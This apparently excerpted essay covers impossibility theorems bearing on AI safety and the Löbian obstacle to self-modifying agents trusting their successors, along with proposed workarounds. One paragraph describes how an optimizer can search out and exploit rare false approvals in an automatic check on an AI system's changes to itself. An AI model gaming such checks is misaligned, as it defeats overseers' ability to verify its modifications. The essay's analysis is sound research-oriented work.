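Termination provers take advantage of this by looking for a quantity that is always a whole number, gets smaller each time a loop repeats, and can't fall below zero. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, the remainder when a is divided by b), until the second number is 0. Starting from (48, 18), it goes to (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. A remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so the second number keeps falling and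 the loop must end, whatever the starting pair. A prover can find many such arguments automatically. If it finds neither a proof that the program stops nor a proof that it runs forever, it returns "unknown" or runs out of time.

In the 2000s Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko developed a prover called Terminator and used it on Windows device drivers, in which an endless loop can freeze the computer. A tool like this may give no answer, but it is meant never to give a wrong one. For ordinary software, Turing's theorem therefore fails both the goal test and the quantifier test.

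One program that a prover can fail on goes through all the proofs of Peano arithmetic and stops if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this program runs forever. But by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a prover that reasons only within Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the program runs forever, at least under the usual formal definition of consistency. A prover with stronger axioms can, but it has the same problem with a program that looks for contradictions in the stronger theory. Ordinary software doesn't need such programs, but the problem does arise when a reasoner has to vouch for reasoning as strong as its own.

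A builder can also refuse to run any program that a prover can't verify. The Linux kernel does something like this with small programs that users load into it, rejecting any that it can't show will finish. Some harmless programs are rejected too, and programmers then have to rewrite them, which is acceptable when the programs are small.

### Theorems about AI

Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, and several arguments about AI safety build on it. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected more than forty theorems and conjectures that bear on AI and sorted them by mechanism:

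- *Deduction*: proof or computation cannot settle a question, as in the halting problem.
- *Indistinguishability*: different causes produce the same data, so no amount of data can tell them apart.
- *Induction*: limited experience fits too many possible explanations.
- *Trade-offs*: no option is best in every respect, as in Arrow's theorem.
- *Intractability*: a solution exists but takes too much time, memory or human effort.

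They found that some results are too specific to be of much use or rest on unstated assumptions. For example, Yampolskiy's own argument that humanity cannot control a superior intelligence rules out only *explicit control*, in which a machine carries out every command literally, and it relies on paradoxical, self-referential commands. They point out that the same proof would show that nobody can have explicit control over another person, or even over themselves. The argument fails the goal test because people live and work together without such control. Another result rules out predicting exactly and consistently what a superhuman AI will do, but still allows imperfect predictions that are good enough.

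The *no free lunch* theorems fail the fit test instead. They show that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Real problems have structure, and a method that exploits it can do better than others.

A result called *uncontainability* is harder to dismiss. By an argument like Rice's, no procedure can recognize in advance every program that would harm people. In principle, a builder could refuse to run any program the procedure can't approve, as Linux does. But nobody has a definition of harm precise enough for a prover to use, so this policy might exclude almost every useful AI system. The theorem may therefore still matter because of the cost test, even if it fails the quantifier test.

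Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever prove an AI system 100% safe, but that probabilistic guarantees are possible. One of their reasons is the limits of deduction. This alone can't support so strong a claim, because we can sometimes prove things about a particular program even when no general method exists. For example, the halting problem has no general solution, but Euclid's algorithm provably halts. Their other reason is better, because a proof about a machine in the physical world needs a complete description of that world, which nobody has. They don't say how high a probability would be enough.

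### Is a more general theorem a better one?

Laudisa (2013), in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that generality, which seems to make a theorem more useful, is a vice in quantum physics. For example, in 2011 Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner proved that no extension of quantum mechanics can predict results more precisely, assuming that anyone could access the extension's extra information at any time and that this information would not depend on where or when they looked. Bohm's theory, which Laudisa considers the only serious candidate for such an extension, doesn't meet the first assumption, because experimenters have only partial access to the exact positions of its particles. Laudisa also suspects that the search for negative results lets physicists put off the harder job of working out what quantum mechanics implies about the world.

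Oldofredi (2019) shares this concern in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* and adds an example. David Malament's 1996 theorem seems to show that a relativistic quantum theory cannot be about particles, but it assumes that a particle's position is what a detector registers. Bohm's theory distinguishes the two.

Laudisa and Oldofredi disagree about a theorem that Nicolas Gisin published in 2011. In relativity, observers can disagree about which of two distant measurements came first. Gisin proved that no deterministic hidden-variable theory can reproduce the quantum predictions and also give results that don't depend on this order. Laudisa objects that Gisin's hidden variable acts locally for whoever measures first, so the proof assumes part of what it is meant to derive. Oldofredi replies that the first result could hardly depend on a choice that nobody has made yet. He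 also sees an advantage in Gisin leaving the hidden variables unspecified, because the theorem then applies to every theory of this kind, including Bohm's.

Oldofredi's argument is stronger, since a general theorem is useful if the theories people care about meet its assumptions. Colbeck and Renner's theorem is equally general but doesn't apply to the most important of those theories. A general theorem is most helpful to builders before they have a design, when it can show which designs are not worth trying.

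### Three objections

The tests draw on a biased sample, because a theorem that physicists have got round makes a better story than one that has held. People take the theorems that held for granted and stop trying to get round them, so nobody counts them. Dardashti lists several that physicists did get round, including one from 1980 in which Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten ruled out a composite graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. Physicists have since found many exceptions, including string theory. Dardashti remarks that one could infer from this record that physicists will get round current theorems too, but the bias weakens that inference.

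The bias can also run the other way, because a theorem that discourages everyone from testing it looks solid, as Coleman and Mandula's did before supersymmetry. History therefore gives no good reason to presume that a new theorem will hold up or fail. It is more useful for showing how a theorem can fail to apply, which a builder can then check for.

Another objection is that physics is a poor guide to engineering, because AI builders can often choose which assumptions hold. *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026), for example, proposes a network design that rejects an assumption of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's 1985 proof, that network delays can be unlimited. The paper notes that the usual ways around the result accept this assumption and deal with its consequences. If computers could detect every crash within a fixed time, they would know when to stop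 waiting, and the proof would no longer apply.

This objection is right about the fit test, because engineers can design a system to fail it. But it makes the cost test more important, since somebody has to install the new network. Some assumptions are also part of the goal. Anyone who wants to check arbitrary programs, for example, has to deal with the halting problem. And builders don't control all the conditions in which their systems run, such as what attackers will try.

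The most serious objection to the quantifier test is that a failing case may be rare enough to ignore. The 1985 proof requires the worst possible delay at every step, forever, and ordinary networks don't behave that way. Aspnes makes a similar point about the *strong adversary*, an imaginary opponent who sees everything that has happened so far and controls the order of events. Real systems probably don't face such an opponent, so researchers also study weaker adversaries, such as one who can't read the messages.

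An optimizer, which searches many options for the one with the highest score, can be much more like the strong adversary. Suppose a check wrongly approves one program in a billion. Someone who submits a few hundred programs will almost certainly never see the error. A random search through ten billion would find about ten wrongly approved programs, and a search that learns from its results might need far fewer attempts. If those programs also score highest, the optimizer will select them. This is a risk for any automatic check on an AI system's changes to itself.

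Each engineering case suggests a defence. Ben-Or's protocol works even against the strong adversary, which can see past coin tosses but can't predict the next one. A termination prover with sound reasoning fails only by returning "unknown", so an optimizer that finds its weak spots gets a refusal. A check based on test scores, by contrast, can approve something bad, and an optimizer can exploit that failure.

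## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot approve its equal: the Löbian obstacle

A check that accepts only proofs never approves anything bad if its axioms are true, but it may approve too little. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how this can keep an agent from approving its equal. They named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* after Löb's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs.

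### Gödel's second theorem

Arithmetic can express claims about proofs because we can code any string of symbols as a number, as a computer does when it stores text. "The theory T has a proof of X" becomes the claim that some number codes a list of statements that is a valid proof of X in T. Logicians write this claim as □X. They express the consistency of T as the claim that no number codes a proof in T of an obvious falsehood, usually 0 = 1.

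By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal theory containing a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). The usual proofs need somewhat less than Peano arithmetic. The theorem also applies to set theory, because one can translate arithmetic into it. It does not apply to some useful theories that contain too little arithmetic, including Euclidean geometry and the theory of addition without multiplication.

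The theorem only limits what T itself can prove. The consistency of many theories can be established by other means, as when set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. George Boolos, in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable*, takes "proved" to mean proved with the whole of mathematics, which leaves no stronger theory to appeal to. If there were a proof, in this sense, that two plus two cannot be proved to be five, there would also be a proof that two plus two is five.

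### Henkin's question and Löb's answer

Gödel's method produces a sentence that is true exactly if T cannot prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that is true exactly if T can prove it. H might be provable and true, or unprovable and false, and neither possibility looks contradictory. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that H is provable. At a referee's suggestion, he stated the result more generally:

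If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The arrow means "if … then", so □A → A means that if T has a proof of A, then A is true. When T is Peano arithmetic, every statement of this form is true. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, Peano arithmetic can prove such a statement only in the trivial case where it already proves A.

Löb's paper ends with a paradox that makes the proof easier to follow. Take any sentence A, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then the condition in B holds, so A is true as well. We have shown that if B is true, then so is A. That is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true. Since A could be any sentence, the same reasoning would prove every sentence.

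Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", which arithmetic can express. It relies on three facts about □:

- *Checking*: if T proves X, then T proves □X. Checking a proof is a routine calculation, and T contains enough arithmetic to carry it out.
- *Joining*: T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Anyone with a proof of X → Y and a proof of X can put them together and add one line to get a proof of Y.
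- *Checking from inside*: T proves □X → □□X. T can carry out the argument for the checking fact itself.

Gödel's method also gives a sentence L, the counterpart of B, for which T proves that L is equivalent to □L → A. If T proves □A → A, then it also proves each of the following lines.

1. L → (□L → A). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → A)). T has proved line 1, so by checking it proves that line 1 is provable.
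3. □L → □(□L → A). This follows from line 2 by joining: given a proof of L, one more line gives a proof of □L → A.
4. □L → (□□L → □A). This follows from line 3 by joining again: given a proof of □L as well, one more line gives a proof of A.
5. □L → □□L. This is checking from inside.
6. □L → □A. If L is provable, then □L is provable too, by line 5, so line 4 gives a proof of A.
7. □A → A. This is the assumption.
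8. □L → A. This combines lines 6 and 7.
9. L. Line 8 is the sentence that L is equivalent to, so the other half of the equivalence gives L.
10. □L. T has now proved L, so by checking it proves that L is provable.
11. A. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for any A, true or false. Only line 7 infers the truth of A from the existence of a proof of A, and if T can make that inference, it can prove A.

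Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which A is 0 = 1. Because T can refute 0 = 1, the statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is the statement that T is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1. Henkin's question is another special case, since □H → H is half of the equivalence that defines H.

Löb's theorem can also give an agent a proof that leads it to a worse choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 brings more. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P is provable, a long enough search finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5. P is then true,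 because the agent gets $5 and classical logic counts a conditional as true when its "if" part is false. The agent's theory can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem it also proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

### A parent and its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat self-modification as a special case of one agent building another. An agent that rewrites itself should usually keep most of its program, so they look for agents that will approve successors much like themselves. They call these *tiling* agents because the same pattern repeats from one agent to the next, like tiles on a floor.

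In the simplest version, the parent and the successor both reason in the theory T and have the same goal. An action is *safe* if it achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. Each agent may take an action only after proving in T that it is safe. Building a successor is also an action, so the parent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

The parent can read the successor's program and confirm, for instance, that its motors stay off until a proof checker has accepted a proof. It can therefore prove:

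For every action b, if the successor takes b, then □(b is safe).

It needs to prove:

For every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe.

(The parent must also prove that nothing important happens if the successor does nothing, which is usually easy.) The two statements differ only by the □, which the parent could remove if it could prove □(b is safe) → b is safe for every action b, that is, that any action the successor proves safe is safe.

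Löb's theorem blocks this step. The parent reasons in T, and □ refers to proofs in T, so the parent can prove □(b is safe) → b is safe only if it can prove that b is safe. To prove this implication for every action, the parent would have to prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones, which is impossible if T is sound.

If the parent knew what the successor would do, it could prove that particular action safe and avoid the step. But if the parent could always predict the successor's actions, it would have little reason to build the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to reason about those actions only in general, a requirement they name after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Demski and Garrabrant use the term *Vingean reflection* for the wider problem of how an agent can reason about and trust agents much smarter than itself.

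### Two numbers in two registers

Suppose an agent can write a number in each of two registers. It earns $20 if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. It gets $0 if it leaves the registers alone, and any other result costs it $1,000. The answer is 2 and 6, but the agent hasn't worked that out and wants to leave the job to a successor.

The parent can prove that the successor will write two numbers only after proving in T that they have the right sum and product. This is enough for 2 and 6, because T proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and so also proves that these equations are true if they are provable.

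But the parent's argument has to cover every pair, including 3 and 5, which add up to 8 but multiply to 15. For this pair, the parent would have to prove that if T proves 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12. Since T can refute 3 × 5 = 12, this amounts to proving that T never proves it, which means proving that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency unless T is inconsistent. The parent therefore leaves the registers alone and gets nothing, although the successor would have earned the $20.

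The parent acts on a proof in T that it already has, but it can't rely on proofs in T that it hasn't seen. If it found the answer itself, it would write 2 and 6 at once, even though its proof would be as worthless as any of the successor's if T were inconsistent. The same limit applies to its own future proofs, so it cannot justify waiting on the grounds that it will choose well tomorrow. The parent lacks *self-trust*, the willingness to rely on conclusions that it, or a successor like it, will reach but that it cannot yet foresee.

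In a case this simple, the parent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that does the addition and multiplication before it writes anything. The parent can prove that this check works without assuming that T is consistent. The obstacle matters for goals that no such calculation can check.

### Ever weaker successors

Giving the successor a stronger theory, one that includes everything in T and more, doesn't help. If the parent can prove that the stronger theory includes T, then a proof that everything the stronger theory proves is true would let the parent prove the same about T, which Löb's theorem rules out.

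The parent also cannot solve this by adding the missing principle to T as an axiom. An agent that reasons in the new theory, T plus the claim that T's proofs are reliable, can approve a successor that reasons in T, but not one that reasons in the new theory. If the axiom instead refers to proofs in the theory that contains it, that theory is inconsistent, because by Löb's theorem it proves every statement.

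An agent can still approve weaker successors. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor in T₄, which can approve one in T₃. The fifth successor reasons in T₀. It may still be able to approve successors that use fragments of arithmetic, but those run out too.

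Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the chain. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can rewrite itself a thousand times before it reaches T₀, and each rewrite uses up a level, however trivial the change. An agent could also start with a theory that contains all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and so trust each of them. But its successor has to use one particular Tₙ, which leaves only n more rewrites. Logicians continue the numbering past the finite numbers with the *ordinals*, which allow still stronger starting theories. Any descending sequence of ordinals is finite, though, so these chains end too.

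Successors also lose the ability to prove some theorems. An agent that moves from T₁ to T₀, for example, can no longer prove Goodstein's theorem, which is about sequences of whole numbers. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The next term is found by replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1, the term after that by replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, although it can prove it for any particular starting number. T₁ can prove the general statement because it proves that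 T₀ has a proof for every starting number, and it has an axiom from which it follows that all those proofs are right.

### What the argument assumes

The obstacle depends on some assumptions in the model and on others in Löb's theorem itself, which are easier to miss.

- *Action only on proof.* The agent never acts on strong evidence. In the register example, an agent that maximized its expected winnings would let the successor write its numbers if they were right more than about 98% of the time, since 0.98 × $20 roughly equals 0.02 × $1,000.
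- *Classical logic with arithmetic.* The agent accepts everything that follows in classical logic from what it already accepts, and its theory contains enough arithmetic to describe proofs. Changing the logic may not be enough to escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the incompleteness theorems also apply to theories with intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false.
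- *Trust as proven soundness.* The parent relies on the successor only if it can prove that everything the successor proves is true. LessWrong's *tiling agents*, a short reference entry, defines trust in this way. Many logics of knowledge simply take it as an axiom that whatever is known is true, but a consistent theory cannot treat its own provability like that.
- *Equal theories.* The successor reasons in the parent's theory or in one that contains it.
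- *No limit on proof length.* □X means that a proof of X exists, even if it is too long for any computer to store.
- *No foresight.* The parent cannot work out which particular actions the successor will take.
- *A standard definition of provability.* The proof of Löb's theorem needs □ to satisfy the checking and joining facts, and some unusual definitions do not. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser counted a statement as provable only if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code number refutes it. For a consistent theory this picks out exactly the same statements as the ordinary definition, yet the theory can prove its own consistency when one expresses consistency in Rosser's terms.

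The model allows proofs of any length but assumes that the parent can't foresee exactly what its successor will do, and these assumptions are in tension. If the successor eventually writes two numbers and stops, T has a proof of exactly what it writes, because one can always turn a record of a finished computation into a proof. A parent that could really use proofs of any length could find this one and approve the successor without trusting T in general. The model excludes this proof on the reasonable ground that a real parent couldn't compute everything that a more capable successor will do. The Löbian obstacle therefore blocks the general kind of argument that a parent would need if it couldn't foresee the result, but it doesn't show that no proof of the successor's safety exists.

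The simple model also assumes a fully known and predictable world. This assumption makes the parent's job easier, so dropping it would not by itself remove the obstacle.

### If humans can do it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that the Löbian obstacle will prevent anyone from building self-modifying AI. Humans think about how to improve their own reasoning and trust conclusions they haven't reached yet, apparently without running into Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argue that machines should be able to use whatever method humans use to avoid it. They want to understand how an agent could coherently approve of its own way of reasoning. Their technical constructions avoid the obstacle but, by their own account, solve only part of that problem.

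The argument from humans is convincing within its limits. It doesn't depend on people having any special insight that machines must lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, claims that humans can beat formal systems at knowing theorems come from confusion about what "provable" means.

But humans may get around the obstacle by settling for less than proof. Nobody has proved that their own reasoning is sound. People trust their future judgement because it has mostly served them well, and they trust other people after watching them work. If machines can do the same, they can manage without proven soundness, but that doesn't give them a way to prove it. A parent that behaved like a human employer would give its successor practice problems and let the successor write the two numbers if it solved enough of them.

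## Ways round the obstacle that keep logic and proof

A parent that keeps proof, instead of relying on practice problems, can still avoid the Löbian obstacle by giving up another of the assumptions behind it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff let the successor's theory differ from the parent's. The mathematician Nik Weaver changed what an agent has to prove before it acts. Dan Willard, a computer scientist, gave up part of arithmetic, and the logician Sergei Artemov rejects the usual formula for consistency. All four approaches are mathematically valid, so their value to a builder depends on how they do on the goal test and the cost test.

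### An endless line of successors

The chain T₅, T₄, T₃ and so on eventually runs out of successors because its numbering counts down. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first construction, the numbering counts up, so the sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on never ends. Each theory in it contains all of Peano arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound.

Each theory consists of Peano arithmetic and a conditional promise about the next. For Tₙ the promise is:

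If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in set theory, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

For any particular n, checking the "if" part is a routine calculation. If set theory is consistent, the check always succeeds, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the check succeeds for every n, because that would amount to proving set theory consistent. Each theory can therefore prove the next one sound, but none can prove the whole sequence sound. Such a proof would lead to a contradiction.

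These theories are consistent but unsound (Fallenstein 2013, *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*). A puzzle about a button shows how they prove some false statements.

### Putting off a task for ever

Suppose there is an endless line of agents, one for each day, and at least one of them has to press a button. Agent 0 reasons in T₀, agent 1 in T₁, and so on. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. Agent 0 can reason as follows.

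1. Agent 1 will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If agent 1 leaves it alone, then T₁ proves that a later agent will press it.
3. Whatever T₁ proves is true, so in that case a later agent will press it.
4. Either way, some agent after agent 0 will press the button.

Agent 0 therefore leaves the button alone. But agent 1 can reason the same way about agent 2, and agent 2 about agent 3, so nobody ever presses it. This is the *procrastination paradox*. Each agent's proof that somebody will press the button has a false conclusion.

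The theories are still consistent. They can prove that agent 1 won't press the button, that agent 2 won't, and so on for each individual agent, without refuting the claim that some agent will.

The paradox disappears if there is a deadline, because the last agent has nobody to rely on and presses the button. It also disappears if an early press is worth enough more than a late one. The paradox can arise even in a finite line of machines, though some researchers find it hard to take seriously because no real line is infinite. If the agents' model of the world has no last day and their goal has no deadline, each of them can justify another day's delay.

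### Enough trust to avoid disaster

Fallenstein's note, which describes work done with Paul Christiano, weakens the promise so that the theories become sound:

If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in set theory, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For some goals, the parent only needs to know that its successor's theory, Tₙ₊₁, is consistent. Suppose the successor proves in Tₙ₊₁ that its action will never destroy the world, but the action does destroy it on some particular day. If the world is computable, a long enough calculation shows this, and the calculation can be written as a proof in Tₙ₊₁. Tₙ₊₁ would then be inconsistent. The parent has proved that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it can conclude that the action is safe.

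The argument works for the goal that somebody presses the button by day 100, but not for the goal that somebody presses it some day. If nobody ever presses it, no finite calculation can show this, because there is always another day to check. Fallenstein's theories therefore do well on the goal test, because they cover prohibitions and tasks with a deadline, which together include most of what a builder is likely to ask for.

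The proof that the theories are consistent assumes only that set theory is. Suppose set theory is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in it. The promise in Tₙ then has a false "if" part, so Tₙ proves no more than Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ amounts to Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on down to T₀. Set theory can prove that every theory in this finite tower is consistent. It therefore proves that if set theory is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, set theory is consistent.

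If T₀ were inconsistent, set theory could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so T₀ is consistent if set theory is. The later theories are then consistent too, because T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent and would contradict itself if T₁ were not, and the same argument applies to each later theory in turn.

The theories lose little strength along the sequence. Each is slightly weaker than the one before, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove this itself. But logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, which cannot keep decreasing forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same strength by that measure.

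Another construction from 2013, *parametric polymorphism*, lets the parent and successor use the same theory. It adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol κ, for an unspecified whole number, and a rule that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves something about κ, the same is true of κ − 1. If the successor proves that its action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. If the handover is also a safe step, the whole plan is safe for κ steps. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor. The theory is sound for every value of κ, because the rule doesn't apply when κ is 0, and if the theorems are true for one value, the rule is true for the next. But this kind of trust works only for goals that can be divided into steps, such as staying safe for κ more steps.

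### Acting on less than truth

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers a machine that may act once it has proved some sentence A, and an assistant that looks for proofs in the same theory. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the machine can't act on the assistant's report that A is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. If the proof is astronomically long, the machine can't check it and so can't act.

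A simple repair is to let the machine act when it has proved either A or □A, the claim that A is provable. This changes the rule for acting but not the logic. James Payor's small tiling result of 2025 uses a similar idea, in which the agent proves that there will be proofs of safety in the future instead of trying to prove safety directly.

Weaver gives two cases that the simple repair doesn't cover. In the first, the machine might prove "A or □A" without proving either half. It should then act, since A seems to be true either way, but its rule doesn't allow it to. In the second, it might need to establish that A(n) holds for every number n, but be able to prove only that each A(n) is provable.

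Weaver's solution is a new predicate, "is assertible", which applies to a sentence if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The main axioms are that if A is true, A is assertible, and that whatever follows from assertible sentences by ordinary steps is assertible too. Weaver leaves out the converse axiom, that if A is assertible, A is true, because it would imply that every justification is sound, including those that rely on the axiom itself. The logic also doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

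Both omissions are necessary, as a version of the liar paradox shows. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, then by the first axiom it is assertible, but it is also not assertible, because that is what L means. So L is false. The argument stops there unless another axiom leads from assertibility back to truth. With that axiom, L would not be assertible, since it isn't true, but then L would be true, which is a contradiction.

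Weaver adds these axioms to a theory of arithmetic, along with one stating that all the main axioms are assertible. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. The proof goes through any derivation line by line. The axioms are assertible, and any line that follows from assertible lines is also assertible. If the machine may act on "A is assertible", this solves both difficult cases. From "A or □A" it can prove that A is assertible, and if each A(n) is assertible, so is the claim that A(n) holds for every n.

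The new rule does little to reduce reliability. If the original theory of arithmetic is sound, Weaver's system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. The same holds when "it is assertible that" is repeated any number of times before the sentence.

Weaver's system lets a machine rely on an assistant that proves A outright, but it doesn't let the machine approve its equal. An equal would also act on proofs of "A is assertible", and from such a proof the first machine can conclude only that it is assertible that A is assertible. Löb's theorem prevents it from removing the extra "assertible". If the system could prove, for every A, that A is assertible whenever "A is assertible" is provable, it would prove every sentence assertible, including 0 = 1.

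The obstacle has therefore returned, but in a milder form. An agent that accepts up to a billion layers can approve a successor that accepts one fewer, and so on for a billion generations. The chain still ends, but the successors all keep the same theory and lose no theorems, and most builders would find that limit acceptable. In 2024 Seth Ahrenbach made a related change to logics of knowledge and belief, replacing their usual axioms with weaker ones that avoid Löb's theorem.

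### Arithmetic without multiplication

Some theories prove their own consistency. Adding the axiom "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms and this sentence" to any theory produces a new theory that proves itself consistent in one line, but the addition makes Peano arithmetic and many weaker theories inconsistent.

*Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) presents theories weak enough to stay consistent when an axiom of this kind is added. They describe arithmetic using operations whose results are never larger than the numbers they start from, such as subtraction and division. They can express 3 × 5 = 15 as a fact about dividing 15, but they can't prove that multiplication is *total*, meaning that any two numbers have a product. The usual proofs of Gödel's and Löb's theorems build new proofs out of old ones, and the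 code numbers of the new proofs are much larger. A theory can't carry out these arguments if it can't prove that such large numbers exist.

Which assumptions a theory has to drop depends on which proofs it must show to be free of contradiction. A theory without the assumption that any two numbers have a product can prove that no proof of a restricted kind, roughly one that does not reuse intermediate results, ends in 0 = 1. To prove the same for ordinary proofs, it also has to drop the assumption that any two numbers have a sum. It can still include every theorem of Peano arithmetic that makes a simple claim about all numbers, rewritten in terms of subtraction and division.

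A parent needs more than consistency, and Willard's theories come close to providing what it needs. They prove that if a statement has a proof, it is true of all numbers up to any x that is not unusually large. If a successor proves that its action is safe on every day, a parent that reasons in such a theory could conclude that the action is safe up to any particular day it can name, which would be enough for a parent with a finite planning horizon.

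The limit still applies to the whole principle. Willard proved a version of Löb's theorem showing that even theories that don't assume every number has a next one cannot prove, for every simple claim about all numbers, that the claim is true if it is provable. Robert Solovay had shown that a theory of this kind that does assume a next number cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs. These two limits leave little room for stronger versions of Willard's result.

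A more serious drawback is that a parent could not assume that any two numbers have a sum or a product, even though approving a successor requires reasoning about a program that may run for a very long time. Willard admits that the theories are awkward "in some serious respects". Their proofs of their own consistency are also poor evidence, because an agent that doubted its theory would learn nothing from an axiom of that theory stating that the theory is consistent.

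Willard wanted to know how people find the motivation to think when no ordinary theory can prove its own consistency. The suggested answer is that a thinking being can assume that what it proves holds for numbers of reasonable size.

### Consistency one proof at a time

Artemov keeps Peano arithmetic as it is and argues that logicians have used the wrong formula for its consistency. The usual formula is the single statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. In some interpretations of Peano arithmetic, "no number" also covers *non-standard* numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number and don't code real proofs. Artemov therefore considers the single statement stronger than consistency as David Hilbert, who began the search for consistency proofs, originally meant it. Hilbert's idea concerned actual finite proofs, and Artemov represents it as an endless series of statements that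 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, that 1 does not, that 2 does not, and so on.

Peano arithmetic can prove each statement in the series by checking one number, but Artemov requires more for a proof of the whole series. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) introduces *selector proofs*. A selector proof consists of a program, called the selector, that takes any n and writes a proof of the nth statement, together with a proof within Peano arithmetic that the program always succeeds.

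Artemov's selector for consistency takes a proof in Peano arithmetic and finds the most complicated formula in it. No formula of arithmetic can define truth for all of arithmetic, but for any fixed level of complexity, some formula defines truth up to that level. The selector picks a definition that covers the whole proof, then shows that the axioms in the proof are true, that each step preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. The proof therefore doesn't end in 0 = 1. More complicated proofs need more complicated definitions of truth, so no finite set of axioms is enough for all of them. Gödel's theorem still rules out selector proofs of consistency that use only a fixed finite set of axioms.

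A much simpler selector also meets the formal requirements. It checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n does not, the selector writes out the check as a proof. If n does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including the required statement. Weaver uses the same reasoning to show that a theory can prove that each case of its consistency is provable, yet not prove that it is consistent. Artemov excludes the simpler selector as contrived, because it would work just as well in an inconsistent theory, and requires a convincing informal argument alongside the formal one. He argues that the traditional view needs a similar judgement to exclude Rosser's definition of provability. This is a fair defence, but a person still has to decide which selectors count.

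Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that the formal part establishes little by itself. A theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T can prove "if T is consistent, so is W". This is trivial when W is T itself, so every theory with enough arithmetic has a selector proof of its own consistency, whether or not it deserves trust. If W contains T plus the claim that T is consistent, no selector proof exists. Selector proofs about selector proofs don't cover any more theories. Gadsby takes no side on whether Artemov's series is the right way to express consistency.

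Artemov concludes that no logical barrier prevents AI systems from verifying their own reasoning. This is true of proofs that already exist: for any particular proof, Peano arithmetic can show that if that proof is a proof of A, then A is true. But a parent that approves a successor has to cover proofs that nobody has found yet. A selector provides a separate proof for each case, and Löb's theorem blocks combining these into a single general statement.

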